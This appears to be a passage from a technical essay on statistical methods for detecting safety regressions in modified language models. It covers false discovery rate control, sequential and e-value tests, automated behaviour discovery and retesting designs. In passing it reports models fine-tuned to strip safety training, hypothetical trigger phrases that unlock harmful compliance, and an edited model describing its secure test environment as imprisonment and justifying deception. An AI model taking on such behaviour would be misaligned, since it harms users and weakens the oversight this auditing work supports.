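Suppose a modification in the invented example raises one weapons category from 5 harmful responses to 15 and changes nothing else. The p-value is 0.012 for that category, 0.056 for the weapons heading as a whole and 0.17 for all ten categories together, so an auditor who tested only totals would miss the increase.

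The double false discovery rate can drop such a category at the heading stage, as it did with the p-value of 0.009 in the earlier table. In the study of medicines in pregnancy, it dropped an anxiety medicine that the ordinary procedure had flagged, because none of the eight other medicines in its group stood out. That loss may have been harmless, since the Australian list rated the medicine low-risk. A hierarchical model mainly suppresses lone rises that are already borderline. In the simplified calculation above, unchanged neighbours lowered the probability from 34% to 24% for 12 harmful responses, but only from 94% to 90% for 15. The tree-based scan is the least vulnerable, because it still tests every category separately and adding the headings makes its threshold only slightly stricter.

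Dolk and colleagues describe a similar danger in research on birth defects. Each defect is rare, so researchers often combine defects with different causes. This can mask a risk, because drugs that harm a fetus rarely affect every organ system. Language models can also have narrow faults, and someone who deliberately trains a model to help with one dangerous task would probably try to leave the rest of its behaviour unchanged.

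Even a single harm category is a group of prompts. Suppose that 5 of the 500 prompts in a category concern nerve agents, and that a fine-tuned model answers all 5 harmfully while the original answers none harmfully. The number of harmful responses in the whole category might rise from 5 to 10, with a p-value of 0.10. If the auditor had chosen in advance to test those five prompts separately, an exact test that treats the two models' responses as independent would give a p-value of 0.004.

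To avoid missing isolated harms, an auditor can test pairs both separately and in groups. One option is to run Benjamini-Hochberg on the separate pairs at 5%, run a grouped procedure that also controls the false discovery rate at 5%, and accept any flag from either. The false discovery rate of the combined list is then at most 10%. The auditor should also test the most dangerous categories separately, regardless of the results for other categories under the same heading.

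### When to fix the groups

An auditor who uses p-values to control an error rate should fix the groups before anyone sees the results. In the earlier table, the double procedure did not flag the category with a p-value of 0.009. If the auditor moved that category from personal harm to weapons after seeing the p-values, the weapons heading would still pass and the procedure would flag all four of its categories. An auditor who can regroup freely can get almost any category with a small p-value flagged this way. De Abreu Nunes and colleagues report general agreement that researchers should assign events to groups before the analysis, on clinical or biological grounds.

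A fixed grouping can still be poor. Cavadino and colleagues repeated their analysis of medicines with broader and narrower groups, at a target of 25%. Their main grouping flagged 11 medicines, five of them high-risk. Broader groups flagged 12, also including five high-risk, and narrower groups flagged six, including two high-risk. Some harms also belong in more than one group. For example, a phishing email is both fraud and a cyberattack. De Abreu Nunes and colleagues describe a Bayesian method in which any two events can be neighbours, so the analyst need not assign each event to a single group.

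Auditors can safely learn groups from separate data. They could use last year's modifications to see which harms tend to rise together, then apply those groups to this year's. If they have only one set of results, they could learn the groups from half of the prompts and test on the other half, though the tests would have less power.

A Bayesian model can also learn groups from the same data it analyzes, but its flags then need confirmation from new data. Johnson, Dolk and colleagues (2026) used such a model in *Case‐malformed signal detection and prioritisation using EUROmediCAT data for pharmacovigilance in pregnancy* and treated all its flags only as hypotheses.

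## Looking repeatedly and testing patterns found by search

Every correction described so far depends on knowing how many comparisons the tester made, and that number can grow without anyone noticing. A developer who tests a model every week and stops when a result looks bad has run many tests, even if the final report mentions only the last one. An AI system that reads thousands of responses, notices a pattern and tests it has also passed over many other patterns it might have tested.

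### How false positives build up over repeated looks

Suppose a developer tests a new build every week on new prompts, using a one-sided 5% test, and no build is worse than the original model. After k weeks, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.95ᵏ if the tests are independent. If the developer instead tests the same modification every week, adding new responses to the earlier ones, successive tests share most of their data, so this chance rises more slowly. The table gives the chance of at least one false flag in both cases, using the normal approximation for the second.

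| Number of looks | New build and new prompts each time | One modification, all responses so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 8% |
| 5 | 23% | 13% |
| 10 | 40% | 17% |
| 20 | 64% | 21% |
| 52 | 93% | 27% |

Neither figure levels off. A developer who kept adding responses and testing at the 5% level would eventually flag any harmless modification.

Dividing the 5% by the planned number of looks, as Bonferroni does, keeps the overall false-alarm rate within 5% but is stricter than necessary when the looks share data. Medical researchers more often use alpha spending, deciding beforehand how much of the 5% to use at each look. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that most such methods assume that data from earlier looks will not change. Health records often change, and a model tester's data would too if a new judge relabelled the responses from previous weeks.

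### The sequential test used for vaccines

The US Vaccine Safety Datalink, a CDC project that monitors vaccines through the records of several health plans, needed a test it could repeat every week. It first chose the sequential probability ratio test, which manufacturers had used to monitor production. That test compares two fixed rates, such as 1% and 3%. Its successor, the maximized sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT), replaces the second rate with whichever higher rate best fits the data, so nobody has to guess the size of the harm in advance.

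In the version for rare events, let O be the number of events so far and E the number expected if the product is harmless. The log-likelihood ratio is

LLR = O × ln(O / E) − (O − E) if O is above E, and 0 otherwise

It measures how much better the best-fitting higher rate explains the count than the expected rate does. Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, describe how to set the stopping boundary by simulation:

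1. Fix the number of looks and the expected count at each.
2. Simulate the whole period many times, for example a million, with a harmless product, and record the highest LLR at any look in each simulation.
3. Choose the lowest boundary that no more than 5% of these highest values exceed.
4. At each real look, calculate the LLR, and flag the product as soon as it crosses the boundary.

Suppose the auditor in the invented example tests one modification in one harm category for up to ten weeks, with 500 new prompts a week. At the original model's rate of 1%, the auditor expects 5 harmful responses a week. Under the normal approximation, the boundary for ten looks is about 2.6.

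| Week (invented example) | Harmful responses so far | Expected so far | p-value without correction | LLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 0.24 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 16 | 10 | 0.049 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 25 | 15 | 0.011 | 2.8 |

An uncorrected 5% test would flag the modification in week 2. MaxSPRT flags it in week 3 because its boundary is stricter, which keeps the false positive rate at 5% over all ten looks. The boundary covers only one modification and one category, so an auditor with 2,000 modification-category pairs would still need to correct across pairs.

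The usual version of MaxSPRT also treats the expected rate as known exactly. Suppose the original happened to give 3 harmful responses in 500, so the auditor expected 3 a week. A modification that left the true rate unchanged would give about 50 in ten weeks against an expected 30, and its LLR would be 5.5, far over the boundary. Running many more prompts on the original helps here too. The auditor can also give both models the same number of new prompts each week and use a binomial version of the test, which checks whether more than half of the harmful responses come from the modified model.

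Pooling several weeks can also hide a sudden change. If ten builds match the original and the eleventh triples its rate, the pooled count is 65 against an expected 55, for an LLR of 0.9. The eleventh build alone has a count of 15 against an expected 5, for an LLR of 6.5. A developer whose model changes every week should test each build separately in addition to running the pooled test.

### What happened when researchers used it

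*Real-time vaccine safety surveillance for the early detection of adverse events* describes how the Datalink introduced MaxSPRT to monitor a new meningococcal vaccine for adolescents, using weekly data from eight health plans. Suling and Pigeot summarize a larger check on past data, in which Brown and colleagues applied the test to six years of records from about eight million insured people. The test flagged four of the five known drug risks and neither of the two allergy drugs used as negative controls, though two controls are too few to estimate a false positive rate.

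Schuemie and colleagues used many more controls. They took US health records from the 2009–10 swine flu season and chose 93 conditions that the vaccine should not cause, such as a bruised toe. They analyzed the accumulated data every month, using two study designs. One compared vaccinated people with patients from the year before. Its errors varied widely between conditions and mostly made the vaccine look harmful. The other compared each person's weeks after vaccination with the same person's other weeks, and had little bias. Overall, correcting for bias with the calibration described earlier changed the results more than correcting for repeated looks did.

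The Datalink's founders had a similar problem in their first trials. According to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, they tested the method on an older whooping cough vaccine that researchers believed caused more seizures than its replacement. The older vaccine instead appeared safer because recorded seizure rates had been rising over time, probably as the health plans got better at collecting data. A change of judge could mislead a model tester in the same way.

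### Betting against the null hypothesis

MaxSPRT needs a schedule of looks set in advance, but a developer may not know how long testing will last. E-values remove that requirement. An e-value is a non-negative number, calculated from data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so a large e-value is evidence against it.

Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis testing with e-values*, explain e-values through betting. A bettor who suspects that the null hypothesis is false starts with 1 unit of money. Before each observation, the bettor stakes all the money on a bet that would not make a profit on average if the null hypothesis were true. The observation then multiplies the money by some factor. The amount of money at any point is an e-value.

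Suppose the null hypothesis is that a modified model's harmful response rate is 1%, and the bettor bets on 3%. Each factor is the probability of the observed label under a 3% rate divided by its probability under a 1% rate. A harmful response multiplies the bettor's money by 0.03 / 0.01, or 3, and a harmless one multiplies it by 0.97 / 0.99, or about 0.98. The bet is fair under the null hypothesis because the expected factor is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97 / 0.99) = 1. The table tracks this bet over an invented run of 55 responses.

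| Responses (invented) | Label | Money afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 11 | Harmless | 0.80 |
| 12 | Harmful | 2.4 |
| 13 to 30 | Harmless | 1.7 |
| 31 | Harmful | 5.0 |
| 32 to 39 | Harmless | 4.2 |
| 40 | Harmful | 12.7 |
| 41 to 54 | Harmless | 9.5 |
| 55 | Harmful | 28.6 |

A tester who wants a 5% false positive rate flags the model when the money first reaches 1 / 0.05, or 20, which happens here at the 55th response. This works because if no single bet is profitable on average, no rule for when to stop can make the whole series profitable, so the expected amount at the moment of stopping is still at most 1. If the tester stops on reaching 20, the expected amount is also at least 20 times the probability of reaching 20, so that probability is at most 1 in 20. This result, called Ville's inequality, holds however often the tester looks.

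Because the bettor can stop at any time, the test requires more evidence at any particular time than a test with a fixed sample size. After exactly 500 responses, an ordinary 5% test against a known rate of 1% would flag a model with 10 or more harmful responses, while the betting test requires at least 12. With 15 harmful responses, the number expected at a 3% rate, the bettor's money would be about 720, and with 5 it would be 0.01.

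Ville's inequality limits false positives but does not guarantee that the test will find a real regression. *Type-II Error Bounds for Test Supermartingales from Lower-Tail Hypotheses* (2026) starts from this asymmetry. The money takes roughly 250 responses on average to reach 20 if the true rate is 3%, and well over 1,000 if it is 2%. If the rate has risen, but to less than about 1.8%, the money will almost certainly shrink towards zero in the long run, and the test may never flag the model. A bettor can reduce this risk by dividing the money among bets on several rates, or by adjusting each bet to the responses so far. Both methods are valid as long as the bettor fixes each bet before seeing the next response.

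The bettor can also test for a change without knowing the original model's rate, by giving both models the same prompts. As in McNemar's test, the bet uses only the labels that change, which are equally likely to change in either direction if the two models' rates are the same. A bettor who expects three quarters of the changes to be towards harm multiplies the money by 1.5 for each change towards harm and by 0.5 for each change away from it. In Kaya's quantization study, 68 labels for one model changed towards harm and 33 changed away from it. If Kaya had fixed this bet in advance, the bettor would have finished with about 110 times the starting amount.

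### A betting test for language models

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, applied this approach to modified models. A scoring function rates each response between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network φ, trained on the earlier responses, chooses the bet, and each prompt multiplies the money by

[1 + φ(original model's score) − φ(modified model's score)] / exp(ε)

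The network learns to give higher values to scores more typical of the original. The tolerance ε is the largest difference the tester will ignore. Dividing by exp(ε) ensures that a bettor can't profit on average from a smaller difference.

They fine-tuned three chat models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each. With ε at zero and up to 2,000 responses, the test detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time and often needed only hundreds of prompts. When both sets of responses came from the same model, false positives stayed below 5%. They repeated that check only 24 times for each model, so the proof is the best evidence for the 5% limit.

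Removing a model's safety training is a large change, and a toxicity score is more informative than a yes-or-no label for a rare harm. The test also checks for any difference between the models, so a flag could mean the modified model has become less toxic.

### Patterns suggested by the responses

An auditor might read the responses of an original and a modified model and notice that the modified one seems worse at questions about medicines. Testing that idea on the same responses would be misleading, because the auditor got the idea from them. As with comparisons chosen after seeing the results, a correction would have to cover every pattern the auditor might have noticed. When an AI system reads the responses, there are too many such patterns to count.

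The usual remedy is to find patterns in one set of responses and test them on another. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, built an automated version:

1. Divide a large collection of prompts into groups by topic, and have both models answer them.
2. Split the prompts in each group into two sets. Show a language model 20 responses from each model, all from the first set, and ask it to describe how the two differ.
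3. Give a second language model that description and one response at a time from the second set. Without knowing which model wrote the response, it scores from 0 to 100 how well the response fits the description of the original.
4. Test whether the original's responses score higher, and apply Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% to all the descriptions from that collection.

The strength of a difference is measured by the AUC, the probability that a random response from the original model scores higher than a random one from the modified model. An AUC of 0.5 means the score is no better than guessing at telling the two models' responses apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

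Pope and colleagues first checked whether the method could find a change they had made themselves. They gave a Gemini model a hidden instruction to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a narcissist or a supporter of gun rights. They tested 36 personas, with four runs each, using prompts on the other 35 topics. On average, 34.6 of the 35 descriptions passed the test. Another language model then judged whether each description identified the persona. At least one did in every run, and on average the descriptions for 65% of topics did. The share was lowest, at 10%, for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which the model rarely expressed even when instructed to. It was highest, at 88%, for a desire to influence the world.

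They then studied three real modifications. Reasoning distillation trained a Llama model on the step-by-step reasoning of a stronger model. Knowledge editing changed ten facts directly in another Llama model's weights. Unlearning was meant to remove a third model's knowledge of Harry Potter. The table shows how many descriptions passed, averaged over three runs.

| Prompt collection | Descriptions tested | Distillation | Editing | Unlearning |
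|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona (values and personality) | 135 | 108 | 41 | 0 |
| BOLD (unfinished sentences from Wikipedia) | 50 | 25.3 | 37.3 | 10 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 15 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 0.7 |

Each description received 120 blind scores for distillation, 200 for editing and 400 for unlearning. The unlearning test was therefore the most sensitive, yet it found the fewest differences, which strengthens the evidence that unlearning had small side effects. These were mostly vaguer or less accurate answers to the BOLD prompts.

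One of the ten edits made the model answer "Tirana", the capital of Albania, when asked where someone had lived. The edited model then brought up Albanian and Soviet politics in response to unrelated prompts. A conventional test of the Persona statements, based on the model's probability of answering yes or no, had found almost no change.

### What a validated description establishes

A description that passes helps tell the two models apart, but it may not be true in every detail. Many descriptions combine several differences, so one that mentions both a clinical tone and a greater willingness to deceive could pass because of the tone alone.

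This matters most for the findings about safety. According to a language model's summary of the passing descriptions, the edited model more often endorsed dominance and was more willing to justify harm or deception. Pope and colleagues leave testing such themes to future work. According to one description, the edited model treated being confined to a secure test environment as imprisonment. That description had an AUC of 0.58 on that topic and 0.49 on the others, which is no better than guessing. An auditor should treat a finding like this as a reason to measure the harmful response rate directly.

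The results also depend on which model does the scoring. For editing, an average of 29 descriptions passed across the three collections with the main scoring model, compared with 14 with a Gemini model and 17 with GPT-5-nano. For distillation, where the changes were larger, the averages were 53, 53 and 45.

Finding and testing one description costs about $0.09 in fees for the outside models, so 200 descriptions for one modification cost about $18.

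### Benjamini-Hochberg with e-values

Pope and colleagues produce one description per topic and then test them all. A more flexible auditor would let early results guide where to look next, but this makes both the number of tests and the amount of data for each depend on chance. A version of Benjamini-Hochberg for e-values, called eBH, handles part of this problem. With K tests and a target rate of α, it finds the largest k for which

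k-th largest e-value ≥ K / (k × α)

and flags the k tests with the largest e-values. It controls the false discovery rate whatever the dependence between the tests, which would also suit an auditor who compares every modification with the same original.

In exchange, it demands strong evidence. Among the 2,000 pairs in the invented example, a single flag at a 10% target would need an e-value of 20,000. A tester can turn a p-value into an e-value with the formula

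e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

for any κ between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of only 5, and reaching 20,000 would take a p-value of about 6 in ten billion. Ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg would need 0.00005 for a single flag.

In the Google DeepMind paper *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), Madras, Wang and colleagues measured how much an AI-driven search needs such a correction. They used language models to search for patterns in other models' behaviour, such as dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, or prompts for which an image model draws too many right-handed people. They compared five search methods, none of which used a statistical test. The simplest asked the model about its own behaviour, and the most elaborate was an agent that kept a research log. They then tried to replicate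 each finding with 100 new queries to estimate how many were false.

The uncorrected searches had an estimated false discovery rate between 40% and 95%. Adding eBH, with half of the queries reserved for testing, reduced the rate to around the 10% target on average but lost 36% of the true discoveries. On the text tasks, the agent with the research log reported 7.5 patterns per run, of which 4.0 replicated. With eBH, it reported 3.2, of which 3.0 replicated.

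### DISCO

Part of that loss comes from having to fix K before the search begins. Suppose the budget allows for up to 30 patterns, but the search uses more queries per pattern than planned and tests only ten. With a 10% target, flagging a single pattern still requires an e-value of 300, whereas 100 would have been enough if K had been set to ten.

Simply replacing K with the number actually tested would break the guarantee. A search might stop proposing new patterns once a false one had a lucky start. K would then be small exactly when a false pattern's e-value was large. Madras and colleagues' method, DISCO, prevents this by restricting what the search can see:

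1. A language model proposes a new pattern or chooses an earlier one to test further.
2. DISCO sends a batch of new queries to the target model and calculates a p-value for the pattern.
3. It converts the p-value to an e-value and multiplies the pattern's running total by it.
4. It freezes the pattern, so that the search can't return to it, once the total reaches a ceiling or the pattern has had a set number of rounds. In the main experiments these limits were 50 and three rounds.
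5. When the queries run out, it applies eBH with K equal to the number of patterns tested.

The proof makes four assumptions. The experimenter must set the ceiling and the number of rounds in advance. The model that chooses patterns may receive only the broad range each total falls in, not the target's responses. The p-values of false patterns must follow a known distribution. Each response must depend only on the current query, which is true of a fixed model without memory.

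Under these assumptions,

false discovery rate ≤ α × A + K_max × H

where A is the highest average total, over the permitted rounds, of a false pattern that has stayed below the ceiling, H is the chance that a false pattern reaches the ceiling, and K_max is the largest possible number of patterns. In one of the paper's examples, α is 0.05, A is 0.75, K_max is 30 and H is 0.0026, so the bound is about 12%, well above the nominal 5%. With a ceiling of 200 and a different κ, it is 5.2%. An experimenter can allow for the difference by running eBH at a stricter level.

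The main experiments used another version of the guarantee, calculated after each run. It limits the false discovery rate to 10% if no false pattern has reached the ceiling, which should be true in about 97% of runs. Counting the other 3% as complete failures raises the overall limit to about 13%.

DISCO averaged 7.1 true discoveries per run on the text tasks and 6.9 on the image tasks, compared with 4.4 and 4.1 for a similar method that fixes K in advance. Both methods had an estimated false discovery rate of 1% or less. The gain varied by task, and both methods made only about one true discovery on a task about mirror-image patterns.

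A simpler rule, which accepts every pattern whose e-value exceeds 1 / α, did nearly as well. It found 7.9 true patterns on the text tasks and 5.9 on the image tasks, also with few false ones. But it doesn't guarantee control of the false discovery rate, which exceeded the target in a simulated search where real patterns were sparse.

None of DISCO's tasks involved harmful responses, and each searched for patterns in a single model instead of comparing two. An auditor could adapt DISCO by sending every query to both the original and the modified model and testing whether the modified model gives harmful responses more often.

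### Rare failures

Neither method is likely to find a rare failure that ordinary prompts do not trigger. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that their method examines typical responses and may miss rare or adversarial failures. If a modified model responds harmfully to 1% of the prompts in a topic, its 20 sample responses will usually give the describing model no harmful response to describe.

Even a correct description would probably fail the test. If the harmful response rate rose from 1% to 3% and nothing else changed, a perfect scoring model would reach an AUC of only 0.51. The weakest differences that passed in the three case studies had AUCs of around 0.57. With 200 scores, half for each model, the sample would contain about one harmful response from the original model and three from the modified one.

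DISCO has a similar limit. Three rounds of 30 queries, for example, give at most 90 responses per pattern. A harm that occurs once in 10,000 responses would appear in fewer than 1% of such tests.

A failure that depends on a trigger may be rare overall but common once the trigger is present. If a certain phrase makes a model comply with every harmful request, a few dozen prompts containing that phrase would confirm it. The hard part is thinking of the phrase, and controlling the false discovery rate doesn't help with that.

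### An endless stream of modifications

A developer who keeps releasing new versions has no final number of tests to correct for. One way to limit the chance of any false flag to 5% is to divide that 5% among all future tests. For example, the j-th test could use a threshold of 0.05 / (j × (j + 1)). The first test's threshold is then 0.025, but the hundredth's is about 0.000005, which makes later regressions much harder to detect.

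Methods that control the false discovery rate over a stream lose less power. Pope and colleagues use one such method, SAFFRON, to keep a running list of findings while their system is still producing descriptions. SAFFRON starts with an error budget. Each test of a plausible candidate uses some of the budget, and each flag adds to it. SAFFRON also uses the number of large p-values to estimate how many tests so far involved no real effect. The developer can therefore keep testing at a useful threshold as long as regressions continue to turn up, but the threshold becomes strict again after a long run of harmless modifications. A version of eBH also works on streams, but it requires the developer to assign a weight to every future test in advance.

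Medical software that learns from new data raises the same problem for regulators. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) treats the approval of each update as one test in a stream. It focuses on bio-creep, in which a product gradually gets worse through a series of updates that each looked acceptable. In simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under policies that did not control an error rate, while policies with error-rate control limited it and still approved most of the beneficial updates.

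Language models could deteriorate in the same way if a developer compared each build only with the one before. Ten successive increases of 0.2 percentage points would raise the harmful response rate from 1% to 3%, and a test with 500 prompts would probably miss every one. Comparing the tenth build with the original model would have a 73% chance of detecting the total increase.

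## From a flag to a decision: retesting, ranking and showing that nothing worsened

A flagged rise may be due to chance, and even a real one is probably smaller than it looks. Before rejecting a modification, a tester needs to confirm the rise on new data and judge how much harm it could do. Unflagged modifications also need attention, because a test that is too small can miss a regression.

### Why flagged rises are overstated

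In the invented example, every true regression is a rise of 2 percentage points, from 1% to 3%. With 500 prompts per category and Benjamini-Hochberg at 10%, the auditor flags a pair only if the observed rise is at least about 3.1 points. Every true regression that is flagged therefore appears at least 50% larger than it is.

| Rule (invented example, true rise of 2 points) | Smallest rise that gets a flag | Average observed rise among flagged regressions |
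|---|---|---|
| No correction, 500 prompts | 1.5 points | 2.4 points |
| Benjamini-Hochberg at 10%, 500 prompts | 3.1 points | 3.5 points |
| Benjamini-Hochberg at 10%, 2,000 prompts | 1.3 points | 2.0 points |

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) proves that, for normally distributed estimates, the exaggeration grows as power falls and as the cutoff becomes stricter. A stricter correction therefore produces fewer false flags but exaggerates the flagged effects more. The paper also proves that if power is below 50%, the 95% confidence intervals of significant results contain the true effect less than 95% of the time. In the second row of the table, power is about 11%, and the intervals for flagged regressions contain the true rise about 77% of the time.

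Inflated estimates lead to follow-up tests that are too small. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes how researchers plan a confirmatory trial around an exaggerated first result and, when the trial fails, conclude that the effect never existed. To detect a rise of 3.5 points, the standard formula would give about 270 prompts per model. If the true rise were 2 points, a retest of that size would miss the regression half the time. The auditor should plan for the smallest rise worth detecting, whatever the first test showed.

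Van Zwet and Cator's remedy is shrinkage, which requires an assumption about how true effects vary. Their formula assumes a normal distribution centred on zero, which fits the invented example badly because 98% of pairs have not changed and the rest have changed a lot. The formula would shrink an observed rise of 3.5 points to about 0.3. A model with a separate probability of no change, like the hierarchical one described earlier, would do better.

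A developer who picks the safest-looking of many candidates has the same problem in reverse. If 200 modifications all have a true harmful response rate of 1%, there is a 73% chance that at least one gives no harmful response to 500 prompts. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) used simulated online experiments to compare ways of correcting the winner's estimated performance. The uncorrected estimate did best when the options differed greatly, but when they were similar the best method was cross-fitting, which chooses the winner on one part of the data and measures it on another. A retest on new prompts works on the same principle.

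### Screening first and retesting the flags

In a two-stage design, the auditor screens every pair with a small test and retests only the flagged pairs with a larger one. Suppose the auditor screens all 2,000 pairs with 500 prompts each at the uncorrected 5% level, which gives about 127 flags. The auditor then retests each flagged pair on 2,000 new prompts and applies Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% to the retests alone. The table compares this design with a looser screen and with testing every pair at full size. Its response counts include only modified models, and its calculations use the normal approximation.

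| Design (invented example) | Pairs retested | Responses from modified models | True regressions found | False flags left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen at 5%, then retest | 127 | 1.25 million | 29 | 2 |
| Screen at 20%, then retest | 430 | 1.9 million | 36 | 4 |
| Test every pair on 2,000 prompts | None | 4 million | 38 | 4 |

The first design finds three quarters of what the full test finds, using less than a third of the responses. Nearly all its misses happen at the screening stage, where 11 of the 40 regressions are not flagged, so a larger retest would hardly help. Loosening the screen to 20% finds seven more regressions and takes about 600,000 more responses. The full test finds only two more than the loosened design and takes another 2.1 million responses.

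The retest needs new prompts as well as new responses. If the first 500 prompts happened to include several that the modified model handles badly, it will probably handle them badly again. The original model must also answer the new prompts, because reusing its first count would distort the retest if that count was unusually low.

Geneticists use this design to search for genes linked to disease, and they have studied whether to discard the first-stage data. *False discovery rate control in two-stage designs* (Zehetmayer and Posch, 2012) distinguishes a "pilot" approach, which uses only the second stage for the final test, from an "integrated" one, which pools both stages. *Robust joint analysis allowing for model uncertainty in two-stage genetic association studies* reports that pooling is more powerful, but the researcher then has to correct for all the original tests instead of only the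 retested ones. In the first design above, pooling would change little because the retest is four times the size of the screen. If the auditor could run only 500 new prompts per flag, the retest alone would confirm about 15 regressions and the pooled data about 20. The estimated size of each rise should still come from the retest, since the pooled estimate keeps part of the first stage's exaggeration.

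The best split between stages depends on their relative costs. *Marker selection for whole-genome association studies with two-stage designs* reports that a two-stage design can save money even when each measurement costs much more in the second stage than in the first. An auditor could therefore use a cheap automated judge for the screen and have people check the labels in the retest, which would also catch flags caused by the judge's errors.

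### Ranking signals by their consequences

Even confirmed flags can be too numerous to investigate at once, and the one with the smallest p-value is not necessarily the most harmful. In a European study of medicines in pregnancy published in July 2026, Johnson and colleagues ranked signals by their likely burden on the population.

The data came from 14 regional registries of birth defects and covered births from 2005 to 2018. The researchers excluded cases with a genetic cause and some others, which left 87,513. They used the Bayesian model mentioned earlier, which learns groups from the data, to analyze 1,611 medicine-anomaly pairs that each had at least three cases. A pair became a signal if the 95% interval for its shrunk reporting ratio lay entirely above 1. There were 153 signals, involving 63 medicines.

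For each signal, the researchers calculated

extra cases per 100,000 pregnancies = number exposed per 100,000 / number needed to harm

extra hospital time = extra cases × average days in hospital in the first year of life

The number needed to harm is how many women would have to take the medicine for one additional anomaly to occur, if the medicine is the cause. The researchers assigned 365 days of hospital time to two anomalies that are always fatal, because the actual time would have been misleadingly short. The table shows four of the 20 highest-ranked signals.

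| Medicine and anomaly | Cases observed (expected) | Extra cases per 100,000 | Days per case | Extra days per 100,000 | Rank | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misoprostol, missing brain tissue (anencephaly) | 5 (0.3) | 5.3 | 365 | 1,959 | 1 | Already known |
| Nasal beclometasone, both kidneys missing | 3 (0.2) | 3.2 | 365 | 1,168 | 3 | Put forward for study |
| Levothyroxine, blocked gullet | 39 (23) | 19 | 56 | 1,047 | 4 | Put forward for study |
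| Levothyroxine, hole between the heart's lower chambers | 452 (394) | 68 | 11 | 739 | 6 | Not significant after adjustment |

The researchers then checked whether differences between registries or birth years could explain the top 20. Five signals were no longer significant after this adjustment, including the one with 452 cases, so a large count does not rule out confounding. Another five were already well known, four as effects of a medicine and one as an effect of diabetes rather than the insulin used to treat it. The remaining ten, involving nine medicines, went forward for independent study.

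These ten are still hypotheses. The adjustment did not cover the illnesses the women were being treated for, and the signal for nasal beclometasone is based on three cases. Its published ratio of 1.2 lies outside its interval of 1.7 to 22, so one of these figures is presumably a misprint. The ranking also favours common medicines. Levothyroxine appears three times in the top 20, with ratios between 1.1 and 1.7, because about 2.5% of the women took it. Of 23 signals with a ratio of at least 3 and at least six cases, only five made the top 20. Johnson and colleagues recommend also giving priority to such signals, since women who take rarely used medicines deserve equal attention.

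### What could replace hospital time for models

A tester could estimate the extra harmful responses per month from the rise measured in the retest and the number of requests in that category, then multiply by a weight for severity. The table shows this calculation for three invented flags.

| Flag (invented) | Confirmed rise | Requests per month | Extra harmful responses per month | Severity weight | Score |
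|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 2 points | 100,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 |
| Encouraging self-harm | 0.5 points | 20,000 | 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Nerve agents | 2 points | 50 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The order depends heavily on the weights. If the weight for nerve agents were 1,000, that flag would drop from first place to last. The pregnancy study has a similar weakness, because counting a fatal anomaly as 365 days makes it equal to about 33 cases of the heart defect in the table. Testers should therefore agree on weights before seeing which modifications they affect, and check whether reasonable changes to the weights would alter the order.

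How easily someone can trigger a harm matters for models in a way that has no close parallel in medicine. Pregnant women don't take a medicine because it is harmful, but people looking for help with an attack will move to whichever model provides it, so past request counts can greatly understate future exposure. For harms that people seek deliberately, the success rate after many attempts is probably a better measure than the rate on a single attempt. The tester should also consider whether anyone can undo the modification, because a company can withdraw a system prompt within minutes but can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded.

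The checks for confounding carry over more directly. Instead of registry and birth year, a tester would check the test date and the versions of the judge and the software. If most of the flagged modifications went through the pipeline in the same week, a pipeline fault is a likely explanation.

### No significant difference and no worse

*SafeStart* (2026) reports a rise that a significance test does not flag. It studies language models built from many sub-networks, called experts, of which only a few run for each word to save computation. When the tester cut the number from eight to four, the attack success rate on plain harmful prompts doubled, from 1.27% to 2.54%. Eight labels changed from harmless to harmful and two changed the other way, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.109. The 95% interval for the change ran from 0 to 2.54 points, so the data are consistent with anything from no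 change to a tripled rate. At two experts the rate was 31.57%, which makes a small real rise at four more plausible.

To support a claim that a modification is no worse, the tester must choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference agreed in advance not to matter. The null hypothesis of a non-inferiority test is that the modification is worse by at least the margin. The modification passes if the upper limit of the confidence interval for p₁ − p₀ is below the margin. An equivalence test also requires the lower limit to be above minus the margin. For safety regressions, non-inferiority is usually enough, because a drop in harmful responses is a problem only if the model achieves it by refusing harmless requests.

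In the table, the original model's rate of harmful responses is 1% and the margin is 1 percentage point. The test uses the upper end of a 90% interval because this gives a 5% chance of wrongly passing a modification that is worse by exactly the margin.

| Prompts per model (invented) | Harmful responses, original and modified | Rise, with 90% interval (points) | Significant rise? | Shown to be no worse by 1 point? |
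|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 and 5 | 0.0 (−1.0 to 1.04) | No | No |
| 2,000 | 20 and 22 | 0.1 (−0.4 to 0.6) | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 20 and 30 | 0.5 (−0.1 to 1.1) | No | No |
| 2,000 | 20 and 34 | 0.7 (0.1 to 1.3) | Yes | No |
| 20,000 | 200 and 260 | 0.3 (0.1 to 0.5) | Yes | Yes |

With 500 prompts, the modification fails even when the two counts are identical. In the last row, the modification is significantly worse than the original, but by less than the margin, so whether to accept it depends on whether the margin was sensible.

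If the modification has not changed the rate, the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of passing is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × 2p₀(1 − p₀) / margin²

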